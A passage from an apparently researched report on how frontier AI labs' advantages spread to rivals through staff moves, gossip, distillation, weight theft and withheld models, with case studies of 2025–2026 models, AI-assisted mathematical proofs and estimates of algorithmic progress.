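These cases fit Lemley's view that hiring hundreds of a competitor's employees is legal but using documents they took is not. The law therefore protects files much better than methods that people can describe from memory, which are hard to protect at all. The courts are also slow compared with the industry. xAI lost its case after nine months, and Apple waited three months for a temporary promise. If an algorithmic insight stays valuable for only a few months, the advantage could be gone before its owner wins in court.

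### How much an insider knows

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research estimates that the inside knowledge from a job at a frontier AI company would be as useful to him as knowing now everything he will know in 2.5 months. That is close to the median estimate of the company employees he asked.

Shlegeris was estimating how much this information would help someone trying to make AI safe, not how much it would help a rival. He thinks the most valuable inside knowledge is how companies train current models to behave well, and the least valuable is improvements in algorithms and model design. A competitor might well rank these the other way round. Shlegeris also talks to company researchers all the time, so a less well-connected person would learn more from joining a company. But employees see only part of what their company knows. He guesses that becoming a technical employee closes more than half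 of the gap in knowledge between an outside researcher like him and the chief executive.

Shlegeris isn't very sure of the 2.5-month figure and would like someone to do a proper survey, but it is a useful rough guide to what a rival gains from one well-informed recruit. If it also holds for algorithmic insights, and effective computing power triples each year as RAND estimates, the recruit's knowledge would be equivalent to about a quarter more computing power. A company that spends billions of dollars on chips could justify paying a great deal for that, although much of the benefit would disappear as the knowledge aged.

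He also lists exceptions to his view that companies have few important secrets. For example, he thinks OpenAI knew well before others that simply scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on tasks with many steps would not produce enormous gains. Rivals cannot learn this by studying a product, because a failed approach doesn't lead to one. They have to hear about it from someone or make the same mistake themselves, so staff moves may do more to spread knowledge of failures than of successes.

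### Papers, gossip and rediscovery

Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI companies have "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He was asking the US government for help against industrial espionage, particularly by China, so he had a reason to stress how valuable and exposed the secrets were. But if a secret really is that short, a researcher can memorise it and explain it in conversation. The listener gains more if their company already has the computing power and software to use it.

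Companies have responded by publishing less. Nolan writes that DeepMind introduced a tougher internal review of research papers and a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI, as the Financial Times first reported in April 2025. By public measures, open-weight developers now catch up with the best closed models in about four to six months, so a paper published after a six-month embargo may describe something rivals already have.

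The embargo may also have increased leaks through departing staff. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions for people who care about research, and Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said DeepMind's hiring balance worsened at about the time the rules tightened. If they are right, DeepMind kept some papers from its rivals but lost some of the people who could have explained them. But the evidence is weak because many other things changed at the same time. Current and former employees also blamed large offers from competitors, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies that were about to go public.

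Ideas also spread by word of mouth. Shlegeris writes that some AI companies are good at tracking rumours about their competitors, and that he often hears about one company from friends at another. Engineers at competing firms in other industries talk to each other too. Von Hippel (1988) explains in *The Sources of Innovation* that they do so because much of the know-how they need is too specialised to appear in print, developing it again is slow and expensive, and the people most likely to have it work for firms that make similar products.

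The economist Edwin Mansfield measured how fast such information travelled between firms in a survey of 100 American companies, published in 1985. Rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop something within about 12 to 18 months, on average, and they generally had details of how a new product or process worked within about a year. These figures don't include the time a rival would then have needed to build its own version.

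AI seems to move much faster than the industries Mansfield studied. A model typically keeps the top score for about seven weeks, so if know-how spread between AI companies at the speed Mansfield found, a secret would outlast several generations of leading models. But open-weight developers catch up in less time than a rival in 1985 took just to learn the details of a new technology. Either know-how now spreads much faster, or followers can do without most of it because they find the methods themselves or copy the leader's outputs.

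There is some evidence that rival developers can each hold the same secret. Shlegeris says that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which are rules for splitting a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more training data, before DeepMind published them in 2022. He does not say whether each company worked them out alone. If he is right, at least two of DeepMind's closest competitors learned nothing new from the paper, and any advantage DeepMind could have gained by not publishing would have been over other developers.

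Companies can also misjudge which of their ideas are secret, and so talk freely about ideas their rivals lack or protect ones their rivals already have. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew how to train models to reason at length.

Withholding a model probably slows gossip only slightly. Outsiders can't check a rumour by using the model, but the developer's employees know as much as before and still have friends at other companies. Developers also sometimes publish results for a withheld model. Anthropic published Mythos's test results about a month after it began using the model in-house, so other developers could see what was possible well before the general release. Shlegeris expects gossip to dry up if AI progress becomes extremely fast and one company pulls clearly ahead, but that would result from tighter secrecy in general, and withholding a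 model would be only one part of it.

### Copying a model's outputs

Distillation requires access to the stronger model but not to its weights or its developer's staff. It usually works as follows.

1. The follower prepares many requests that cover the skills it wants, such as programming problems.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, known as the teacher, and saves the answers, along with any reasoning that the teacher shows.
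3. It discards bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to give the remaining answers when it receives the same requests.
5. It may also ask the teacher to mark the student's attempts, and reward the student for good marks in further training.

In the fourth step, the student assigns a probability to each possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. Training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's tokens more likely, by reducing the loss

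loss = −Σ log p(token | request and earlier tokens)

where p is the student's probability for the token that the teacher actually chose, and the sum runs over all tokens in the answer. The loss would be zero if the student were certain of every token the teacher chose.

Distillation saves computing power because the teacher has already learned to find good answers. Suppose the teacher solves hard problems in one attempt out of two and the student in one out of 100. Working alone, the student's developer would need about 100 attempts to get one correct solution to train on, while the teacher would need about two. The student still has to learn to use the solutions, and it learns nothing directly about the teacher's data, design or training recipe.

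In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. AI Central's *A week of new models* reports that in April Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Both accusers had an interest in the charge, because Anthropic sells the product it says the companies copied and has long argued for tighter limits on chip exports to China, while the White House was presenting China as a rival.

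Sixteen million exchanges would cost a well-funded company relatively little. If each answer contained 1,000 tokens, the total of 16 billion tokens would cost $480,000 at the $30 per million output tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-5.5 in April. Answers ten times as long would cost $4.8 million. Price alone is therefore unlikely to stop distillation of a released model, and a developer that wants to prevent it has to detect it or keep the model off the market.

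Pretraining a large model takes trillions of tokens, so the answers would be only a small part of the student's training text. They would be most useful late in training, when a model that already has broad knowledge learns to solve long problems, write working code and use tools. A follower would still need its own pretrained model, which takes many chips.

People disagree about how much of the followers' progress comes from distillation. Anthropic says it is a large part of why Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier, while Anson Ho doubts that it could make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power.

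Shlegeris argues in an essay that AI companies can't have much secret know-how, because open-weight models are not far behind even though their developers have fewer chips and worse data. But he adds in a footnote that these developers probably relied heavily on distillation, which makes their algorithms look better than they are. If so, the short lag of open-weight models is weaker evidence that know-how spreads quickly than his main argument suggests. Followers might fall much further behind if the leaders stopped selling their best models.

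Sixteen million exchanges could help a student model greatly or do little, depending on how good the answers are and how well the problems are chosen. The best evidence of their effect would come from training the same model with and without the teacher's answers and comparing the two versions. The accused companies could run that experiment, but they have little reason to publish the results.

Outsiders cannot distil a model until they can use it. If a follower needs one month to collect answers and two to train on them, it will match the skills it copies three months after the release. If the developer holds the model back for four months, the follower will match those skills seven months after the developer finished the model. The delay adds directly to the lead, unless another company sells an equally good model in the meantime and the follower distils that one.

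A developer can also make distillation harder without withholding the model. It can hide the model's reasoning, or sell finished products, such as coding assistants, instead of direct access to the model. Shlegeris expects developers to sell more finished products because these earn higher profits, and he points to OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. A follower can still record what these products do, but it learns less about the underlying model. Developers that hide more in this way have less to gain from withholding the model.

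### Stolen weights and unauthorised access

A thief who copies a model's weights gets everything the model can do at once, without having to collect its answers or train a student model. But the thief does not get the means to make the next model. Wang and Fanelli told Schneider and Hauser that a thief would also need code that matches the weights, which can't always be reconstructed, and enough chips to serve customers. Fanelli expected a thief without the developer's experience of running huge training jobs to fall behind again quickly. In 2024 he pointed out that anyone who stole GPT-4 would have a model that OpenAI had finished training two years earlier.

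This reasoning applies less well to a withheld model, which is newer than anything on sale. In *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an article for the national security news site The Cipher Brief, Christopher Covino and Oscar Delaney argued that theft of unreleased internal models is a greater risk to the United States than theft of public ones. They cited expert estimates that China was then only seven to ten months behind, and said companies cannot protect these models without government help. A thief who took a model capable of AI research could also use it to help build the next one.

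Withholding a model reduces the number of places where its weights are stored, since a company that sells a model widely usually has to run copies in several data centres, including those of its cloud partners. But it also makes each copy more valuable to a thief. It's unclear which effect is larger, and this probably depends on how well the company guards the copies it keeps. Anthropic said it postponed pretraining its next model partly to protect its weights better.

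Companies rarely say much publicly about actual thefts. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that people were surely trying to steal AI companies' algorithmic secrets and that "they may be succeeding", but he gave no example. Kratsios's memo accused foreign organisations of distillation, which involves using a model against its owner's wishes rather than taking its weights. These statements show that the companies and the government take espionage seriously, but outsiders can't use them to estimate how often it succeeds.

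The clearest recent failure to keep a withheld model private involved unauthorized use of the model rather than theft of its weights. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it to about 40 vetted partners under Project Glasswing. Two weeks later it confirmed it was investigating reports that a small private group had been using the model without permission since the day it was announced, through an outside supplier's systems. David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that with thousands of users across the partner companies, a leak was "bound to happen".

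People who can query a model can collect its answers but cannot run it themselves, so Anthropic can cut them off. How much the group learned depends on how much it used the model before being cut off. There is no public evidence that a competitor gained anything from the breach, and a small group that wanted to try the model would be a very different threat from a company that wanted to train on its answers. The breach shows that sharing a model with partners makes some distillation possible again, because the developer has to rely on security at many other companies.

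Sharing the weights would be much riskier. Meta at first gave LLaMA's weights only to approved researchers, but within about a week copies were circulating online and Meta could not withdraw them.

### Ranking the routes

Withholding also affects two ways rivals can catch up without taking anything from the developer. The first is learning that a capability is possible. Rivals get no hint of this if the model is wholly secret, but few companies stay silent for long. The second is independent rediscovery, which continues whatever the developer does but may be slower if rivals would otherwise have used the withheld model in their own research. At present, the size of this slowdown depends on how much better the withheld model is than the models rivals already have.

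The table ranks the six routes by how much withholding slows each one, from most to least. A high rank does not mean the route is important. For instance, if followers got little from distillation, closing that route would gain the developer little time.

| Rank | Route | How fast it works | How much withholding slows it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distillation | Weeks to months once a follower has access | Almost completely until release, unless a rival sells an equal model or access leaks | High, because followers need the model's answers |
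| 2 | Knowing that a thing is possible | At once, after an announcement or leak | Completely if the model stays secret, and hardly at all if the developer announces it | Moderate, because few such secrets last |
| 3 | Rediscovery | From almost no time to years, depending on the idea | Slightly, by denying rivals a research tool | Low, because nobody has measured how much rivals' research gains from the leader's models |
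| 4 | Published or rumoured ideas | Probably months, against about a year in Mansfield's survey | Slightly, because outsiders cannot check rumours against a product | Moderate, because most of the evidence is personal accounts |
| 5 | Theft | At once for weights, if the thief has enough chips | Unclear, because there are fewer copies but each is worth more | Low, because successful thefts may never become public |
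| 6 | Staff moves | Weeks to months after a recruit starts | Not at all, unless fewer people work on the model | High, because leavers take their knowledge whether or not the model is on sale |

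## What rivals did while models were held back

Records of released models show how quickly rivals match a model they can buy and test. In several cases since 2022, a developer withheld a strong model, and outsiders later learned roughly when the developer had it. These cases show what rivals achieved in the meantime, though each is an imperfect test of whether withholding preserves a lead.

The main difficulty is telling copying from parallel work when looking from outside. A rival that matches a withheld model may have learned something from it, or may have been building an equivalent all along. The time between the model's announcement and the rival's release helps to separate the two, since Ho estimates that a follower needs about three months to train a model with a newly learned method. A rival that releases an equal model two weeks after the announcement must have started work before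 it, while one that takes four months could have copied.

In the table, a match means only that the rival drew level on the measure in the last column.

| Withheld model | How long the developer held it back | First known match | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 7 months, to March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, almost a year after GPT-4's release | ECI |
| o1 | Unknown period to September 2024, with its full reasoning hidden afterwards | DeepSeek-R1, 4 months after release | DeepSeek's own tests |
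| OpenAI's olympiad model | Announced in July 2025, then unreleased for months | A Google DeepMind model, within days | Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 months, February to June 2026 | GPT-5.5, on sale 16 days after the announcement | One simulated network attack, 3 successes in 10 |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview | Still restricted in May 2026 | None in the same tests | The same attack, 6 successes in 10 |
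| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown period to September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, by October | Mowshowitz's judgement |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Late August 2026 to at least late November | Alpöge and Buckmaster, 73 days after the announcement | A stronger theorem on the same problem |
| Anthropic's research versions of Claude | August 2026 or earlier to at least late November | None known by early December | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis |

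### GPT-4 and o1

OpenAI finished GPT-4 in August 2022 and kept it private until March 2023. No rival had an equal model on sale by then, and none did for almost another year, even though rivals could query GPT-4 throughout that time. Withholding the model therefore cannot explain most of OpenAI's lead.

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and sold access to it, but showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. The full reasoning would have been especially useful for distillation, because a student model trained on the steps can learn how to reach an answer. Hiding it did not hold competitors off for long. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, along with its weights and a description of its training method.

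DeepSeek reported that R1 roughly matched o1 on mathematics and programming problems, but R1 still trailed o1 on WeirdML and on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose.

Four months is long enough to copy a method, and Shlegeris and Ho have heard reports suggesting that o1's release helped rivals. If OpenAI overestimated what its competitors knew, and Anthropic reproduced the method within weeks, OpenAI might have kept its advantage longer by saying nothing. Both reports are hearsay, but together they are the best evidence in these cases that complete silence can protect a lead better than releasing a model and hiding the details.

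### Two olympiad results in one week

The International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school pupils, sets new problems every summer, so it allows a nearly same-day test of private models. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced within days of each other that experimental models had reached the gold-medal standard. Both solved five of the six problems.

Neither company could have copied the other in a few days. OpenAI planned to hold its model back for months, but that could not make OpenAI the only developer with that ability, since Google DeepMind already had it. Both might still have relied on the same earlier ideas, which could have reached them through people who changed jobs or read the same papers.

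A contest on a fixed date also doesn't show when each company first reached the standard. The announcements would have looked the same if OpenAI had been ready in the spring and Google DeepMind only the week before. The result is good evidence that the two were close on one narrow skill in July 2025, but weaker evidence about their best models in general.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it published scores from its own tests. The model led on 17 of 18 benchmarks, according to R&D World (2026), but its margins varied widely. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks, it scored 77.8% against 57.7% for GPT-5.4, the best rival on sale. On the 2026 US mathematical olympiad it scored 97.6% against GPT-5.4's 95.2%, and on a set of graduate-level science questions it led Gemini 3.1 Pro by only 0.2 points. Rivals had therefore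 nearly matched Mythos in some skills before Anthropic announced it.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because of its hacking ability, which AISI tested independently. In April, AISI reported that it was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI later also used to test GLM-5.2. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, while no model could solve any of them a year earlier.

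OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. A week later, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step cyberattack in two of ten attempts, according to Yellow's *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. In May AISI reported three in ten, the same as Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI concluded the recent jump in cyber capability was not limited to one family of models. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", an attack on an industrial control system. According to The Decoder, both got stuck on the ordinary computer systems that an attacker has to pass through first.

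OpenAI had caught up with the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic announced, but Anthropic already had a better one. In May AISI also published results for a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in three of ten.

Ten attempts per model are too few to measure the difference well. If GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos were equally good at The Last Ones, and their nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, Mythos would still get six or more of them almost one time in five. Cooling Tower is somewhat better evidence of a real gap, because only one of the two models finished it.

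OpenAI cannot have built GPT-5.5 in response to Mythos. According to AI Central, GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's first model since GPT-4.5 to start from a newly trained base, and 16 days is far too short to train one. OpenAI had also said in March, before Anthropic's announcement, that it needed chips for an unreleased model code-named Spud. The announcement might have persuaded OpenAI to release GPT-5.5 sooner, but OpenAI had already done most of the work. The case therefore shows that two developers built models with similar hacking skills at about the same time, but not how quickly a rival further behind could have caught up.

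On 9 June Anthropic put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale. It also released Mythos 5, which improved only modestly on cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. By that measure, four months of private use had not yet given Anthropic a second jump in hacking ability, although four months is a short time to build a new generation of model. GPT-5.5 was already on sale by then, which fits Amodei's view that Anthropic lost much of its lead by waiting.

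Mythos is also a poor test of deliberate withholding because, as R&D World argues, a shortage of computing power probably influenced the decision to withhold it. Three days before the announcement, Anthropic stopped customers from using their subscriptions with outside agent programs, and its manager for Claude Code described capacity as something the company had to manage. The Claude website had been down for about 27 hours over the previous 90 days (98.73% uptime).

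### OpenAI's head start with Astra

Most cases show only when a rival caught up, but for GPT-6 Astra, someone inside the company described what early access had been worth. On 5 September 2026, days after the release began, OpenAI's Codex lead, Thibault Sottiaux, wrote on X that Astra had probably been the company's biggest competitive advantage while it was not generally available. He said productivity had risen so much that OpenAI moved some of its plans forward by six months, and that products planned for mid-2027 would now appear at DevDay, its developer conference.

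*Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes the post as evidence that leading developers are "basically living in the future". Sottiaux is well placed to know how his team works, and his claim supports the view that exclusive use brings some gain. But he was talking about "some" plans, and apparently about software products. Current models are best at writing software, and finishing a product early does not mean the next model will also arrive early.

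The six months also measure OpenAI's progress against its own schedule, which a team can easily beat if it expected slow progress. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI gained on Anthropic without knowing how far Anthropic's plans moved in the same period, when its staff had their own unreleased models. Sottiaux also had a product to promote. His post should not be read as a claim that private use of Astra put OpenAI six months further ahead.

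Liberty warns that a private lead "may reproduce itself", because a developer can already be using its next model by the time rivals can buy the last one. The dates fit the first half of that argument. OpenAI began training a stronger model on 28 August, shortly before customers could use Astra. Companies further behind can rent the leaders' released models, but these may be a generation old. Meta, for example, reportedly spends billions of dollars a year on Claude.

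### A rumour and 10,000 agents

The stronger model soon led to the most detailed public record of what happens when a rival hears about private work. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to each. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems using models from several companies, including OpenAI.

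On 1 September, OpenAI researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), they responded by having their new model work on all the open problems.

1. They gave different groups of agents (copies of the model that can run code and exchange messages) different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others that it can break down.
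2. They also tried easier problems. Nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours solved one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction.
3. They then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution.
4. They used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others.
5. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of around 10,000 found a proof that the fluid can break down. Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into a form that software could check.

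The Navier–Stokes agents produced about 130 billion tokens of output. At OpenAI's GPT-5.5 price of $30 per million tokens, that would cost $3.9 million, consistent with the "millions of dollars" that executives mentioned to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

The rumour was partly wrong. When OpenAI contacted Buckmaster and Alpöge after finishing, it learned that they had solved a version of the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes. The rumour had still been enough to start a large project. Believing that a solution was possible helped OpenAI within days because it already had a model that could do the research. A company without one would have gained little. A follower therefore needs the three months of training to match a model, but a developer that already has an equally good one can repeat a discovery without that delay.

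OpenAI announced its result on 8 September, 12 hours after Buckmaster announced his and Alpöge's. The two sides disagree about what OpenAI took from the rumour. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI already had a team on the problem and turned to "forcing", a neglected version in which an outside force acts on the fluid, only after learning of the pair's approach. OpenAI says that its agents covered every version and that neither the agents nor its researchers saw the pair's work before publication. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but calls this unlikely.

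Outsiders can't settle this by comparing the proofs. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed an unusual strategy for such problems. Two teams that start from the same papers can produce similar results without copying each other. But if Buckmaster is right about the change of focus, OpenAI could have gained a useful hint without seeing any of the pair's work.

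OpenAI did not stay ahead on this problem for long. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster published a result in which the fluid breaks down with no outside force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls this stronger than the version OpenAI released in September. The pair had a lot of AI help, but it is unclear how much came from unreleased models, so the result does not necessarily mean that Anthropic's private model had caught up with OpenAI's.

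### How far outsiders have checked the proofs

A proof is useful evidence about a withheld model because people can check it without using the model. Most of the recent ones come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every logical step. Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file (Hindustan Times, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*), so someone still has to check that this statement matches the real problem. The table gives the state of the main claims in late November.

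| Claim | Announced | State of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI) | 8 September | The Lean code probably contains a valid proof, but a different one from the paper |
| First half of the Yang–Mills problem (OpenAI) | 26 October | Five physicists accepted the Lean code, but OpenAI had not shared the written proof |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (Alpöge and Buckmaster) | 20 November | The pair released Lean code, but not yet a numerical certificate on which the proof depends |
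| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge, with Claude) | 20 November | Independent groups certified the Lean code, and mathematicians were still working out the argument |

Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found the mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. The Yang–Mills problem asks whether the equations behind much of particle physics have a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that OpenAI chose a committee of physicists to examine its answer, and that they admitted they did not fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

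The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. It says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier attempt, published on 10 August, in which an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect those techniques to lead to a full proof. Alpöge released a full proof 102 days later, after working with an internal version of Claude.

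His proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day, the volunteers and organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, had checked it, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that Mathlib states the hypothesis correctly, dozens of people compiled the code, two tools compared its theorem with Mathlib's statement, and several independent programs checked the steps. Luke Sernau, presumably the former Google engineer who wrote the "no moat" memo, and colleagues at Anthropic then shortened the proof to about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking that version on 26 November.

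The proof is therefore very likely correct. Its implications for Anthropic's lead are harder to judge. Alpöge chose the approach and says Claude then "far outpaced me", so the proof reflects an expert's judgement as well as the model's ability. No other developer had announced an equivalent by early December, but rivals may not have tried for long. OpenAI's agents worked on the open Millennium problems for only a few days in September before OpenAI moved them to Navier–Stokes. Companies also tend to publicise their models' successes rather than their failures, though Anthropic's August post was an exception.

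Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks the Riemann proof as the least understood of the three that Alpöge and his collaborators released that day. The proof apparently draws on several advanced areas of modern mathematics. A rival that downloads the code gets a correct answer but does not learn how to train a model that could find it.

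On the same day, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a second proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo that mathematicians are still checking. Masullo had worked without AI and had shared the draft with other mathematicians months before. The two announcements came hours apart, so anyone who had only those might have wrongly guessed that one author was following the other.

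These results also show how badly outsiders can misjudge what private models can do. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. A rival that used public information to judge how far behind it was would probably have made a similar mistake.

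### Cases that nobody can count

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at the two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to these sources, both companies still had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones in late November, and some staff wanted to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. The sources are anonymous and many were arguing for a policy, but the mathematical results make it easy to believe that both companies had such models. If they did, each company's private model has at least one private competitor, and nobody outside the companies knows which is better.

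The cases in the first table are also a biased sample. All of them became public because the developer released the model, announced it or used it to produce something it wanted to show. The table therefore omits any model that a company has kept secret for a year without a rival matching it, which would be the best evidence for withholding. It also omits any secret model that a company quietly dropped after falling behind. Outsiders can't tell which kind is more common, so an average of the known intervals would not reliably estimate how long a secret model stays ahead.

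A better test would compare private models on the same date. AISI has already tested a version of Mythos that most customers could not use, and the companies could let AISI run the same tasks on their best internal models every few months. AISI could then report how often the leader changed without publishing the scores.

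## Whether leads rest on secrets or on computing power

A developer can be ahead because it has more chips than its rivals or because its methods get more out of each chip. If the lead comes from chips, rivals without them stay behind even if they can buy the model, so withholding adds little. If it comes from methods, it lasts only until rivals learn them, and secrecy is the developer's main protection.

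The two advantages multiply:

effective computing power = computing power × efficiency of methods

A developer with ten times a rival's chips and methods twice as efficient has twenty times the rival's effective computing power. Outsiders can estimate chips from contracts, spending and electricity use, but they have to infer efficiency from results.

### Pushing the frontier and catching up

As methods and data improve, developers need less computing power to train a model to a given standard. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, and its rate depends on whose progress they measure. Frontier progress is how much further the leader can get with the same computing power. Catch-up progress is how quickly the computing power needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Catching up can be faster, because followers know that the goal is reachable and can train on the leader's outputs.

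The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress is threefold a year, which Anson Ho and colleagues published in 2024 using data on pretraining from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures. One is Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold. The other comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which found that the price of running a model to reach a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, or about threefold after adjusting for cheaper chips and competition.

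Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind later arrived at roughly sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They assumed that a model's score depends on its training compute as follows:

score = k × log(training compute) + b

k is how much the score rises with more computing power, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from 12 of Meta's Llama models, and any rise in b counts as algorithmic progress. The result is very sensitive to k. If k were actually half as large, the same data would imply progress of more than 36-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* acknowledges that different assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

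A researcher on the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, measured catch-up directly in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The researcher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on the Artificial Analysis index. For each level, the researcher found the models that had reached it with the least training compute so far, and fitted a line to estimate how quickly that minimum fell. The median decline across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the researcher's judgement was about 60-fold.

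The yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability level was about twofold at one level and 30,000-fold at another. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two inefficiently trained models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were responsible for the high figures, since almost anyone could match them with less compute. The researcher removed both, which lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the objection. Other objections still stand. Later models may have been trained more heavily for public benchmarks, and reasoning models do more of their computing when they answer questions, which training figures leave out.

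After weighing other work, the researcher estimated 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and 200-fold. The commenter's forecast for one DeepSeek model implied about 13-fold, and both the researcher and the commenter agreed that threefold is too low for catching up. Epoch AI and Google DeepMind used a similar direct method in an appendix and got a median of about tenfold, though they considered it unreliable. Catch-up progress is therefore probably at least several times faster than the old threefold figure, but how much faster is unknown.

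### What a match costs later

Suppose a leader spends $100 million on the computing power for a training run, and that chip prices do not change. If the cost of matching it falls by a factor of g each year, then after t months a match costs

$100 million ÷ g^(t/12)

The last column of the table gives the time until a follower with only $10 million can afford the match.

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost of a match after 6 months | Cost after 12 months | Wait for a follower with $10 million |
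|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $58 million | $33 million | 25 months |
| 6-fold | $41 million | $17 million | 15 months |
| 16-fold | $25 million | $6.3 million | 10 months |
| 60-fold | $13 million | $1.7 million | 7 months |

The measured lag of open-weight models is much closer to the wait of seven to ten months implied by MIRI's rates than to the two years implied by the threefold rate. MIRI's rates and the measured lag both come from the dates on which cheaper models reached certain scores, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

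The follower's budget may also grow. If it tripled every year, the wait at the threefold rate would be about 13 months instead of 25. On the other hand, the table leaves out the cost of experiments and failed attempts.

### How GPT-3 spread

The best-documented case of catching up involves GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in May 2020, two and a half years before ChatGPT. In 2022, Ben Cottier studied GPT-3 and eight similar models for Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, and interviewed or wrote to about 30 experts.

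Seven months after GPT-3, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, but it did not publish a paper on it until December 2021. Anyone judging by publication dates would have thought DeepMind took 19 months. The first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 itself was Meta's OPT-175B, which appeared after 23 months and was about 2% less accurate on average. The table gives Cottier's central estimates, some of which are very uncertain.

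| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Computing cost including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

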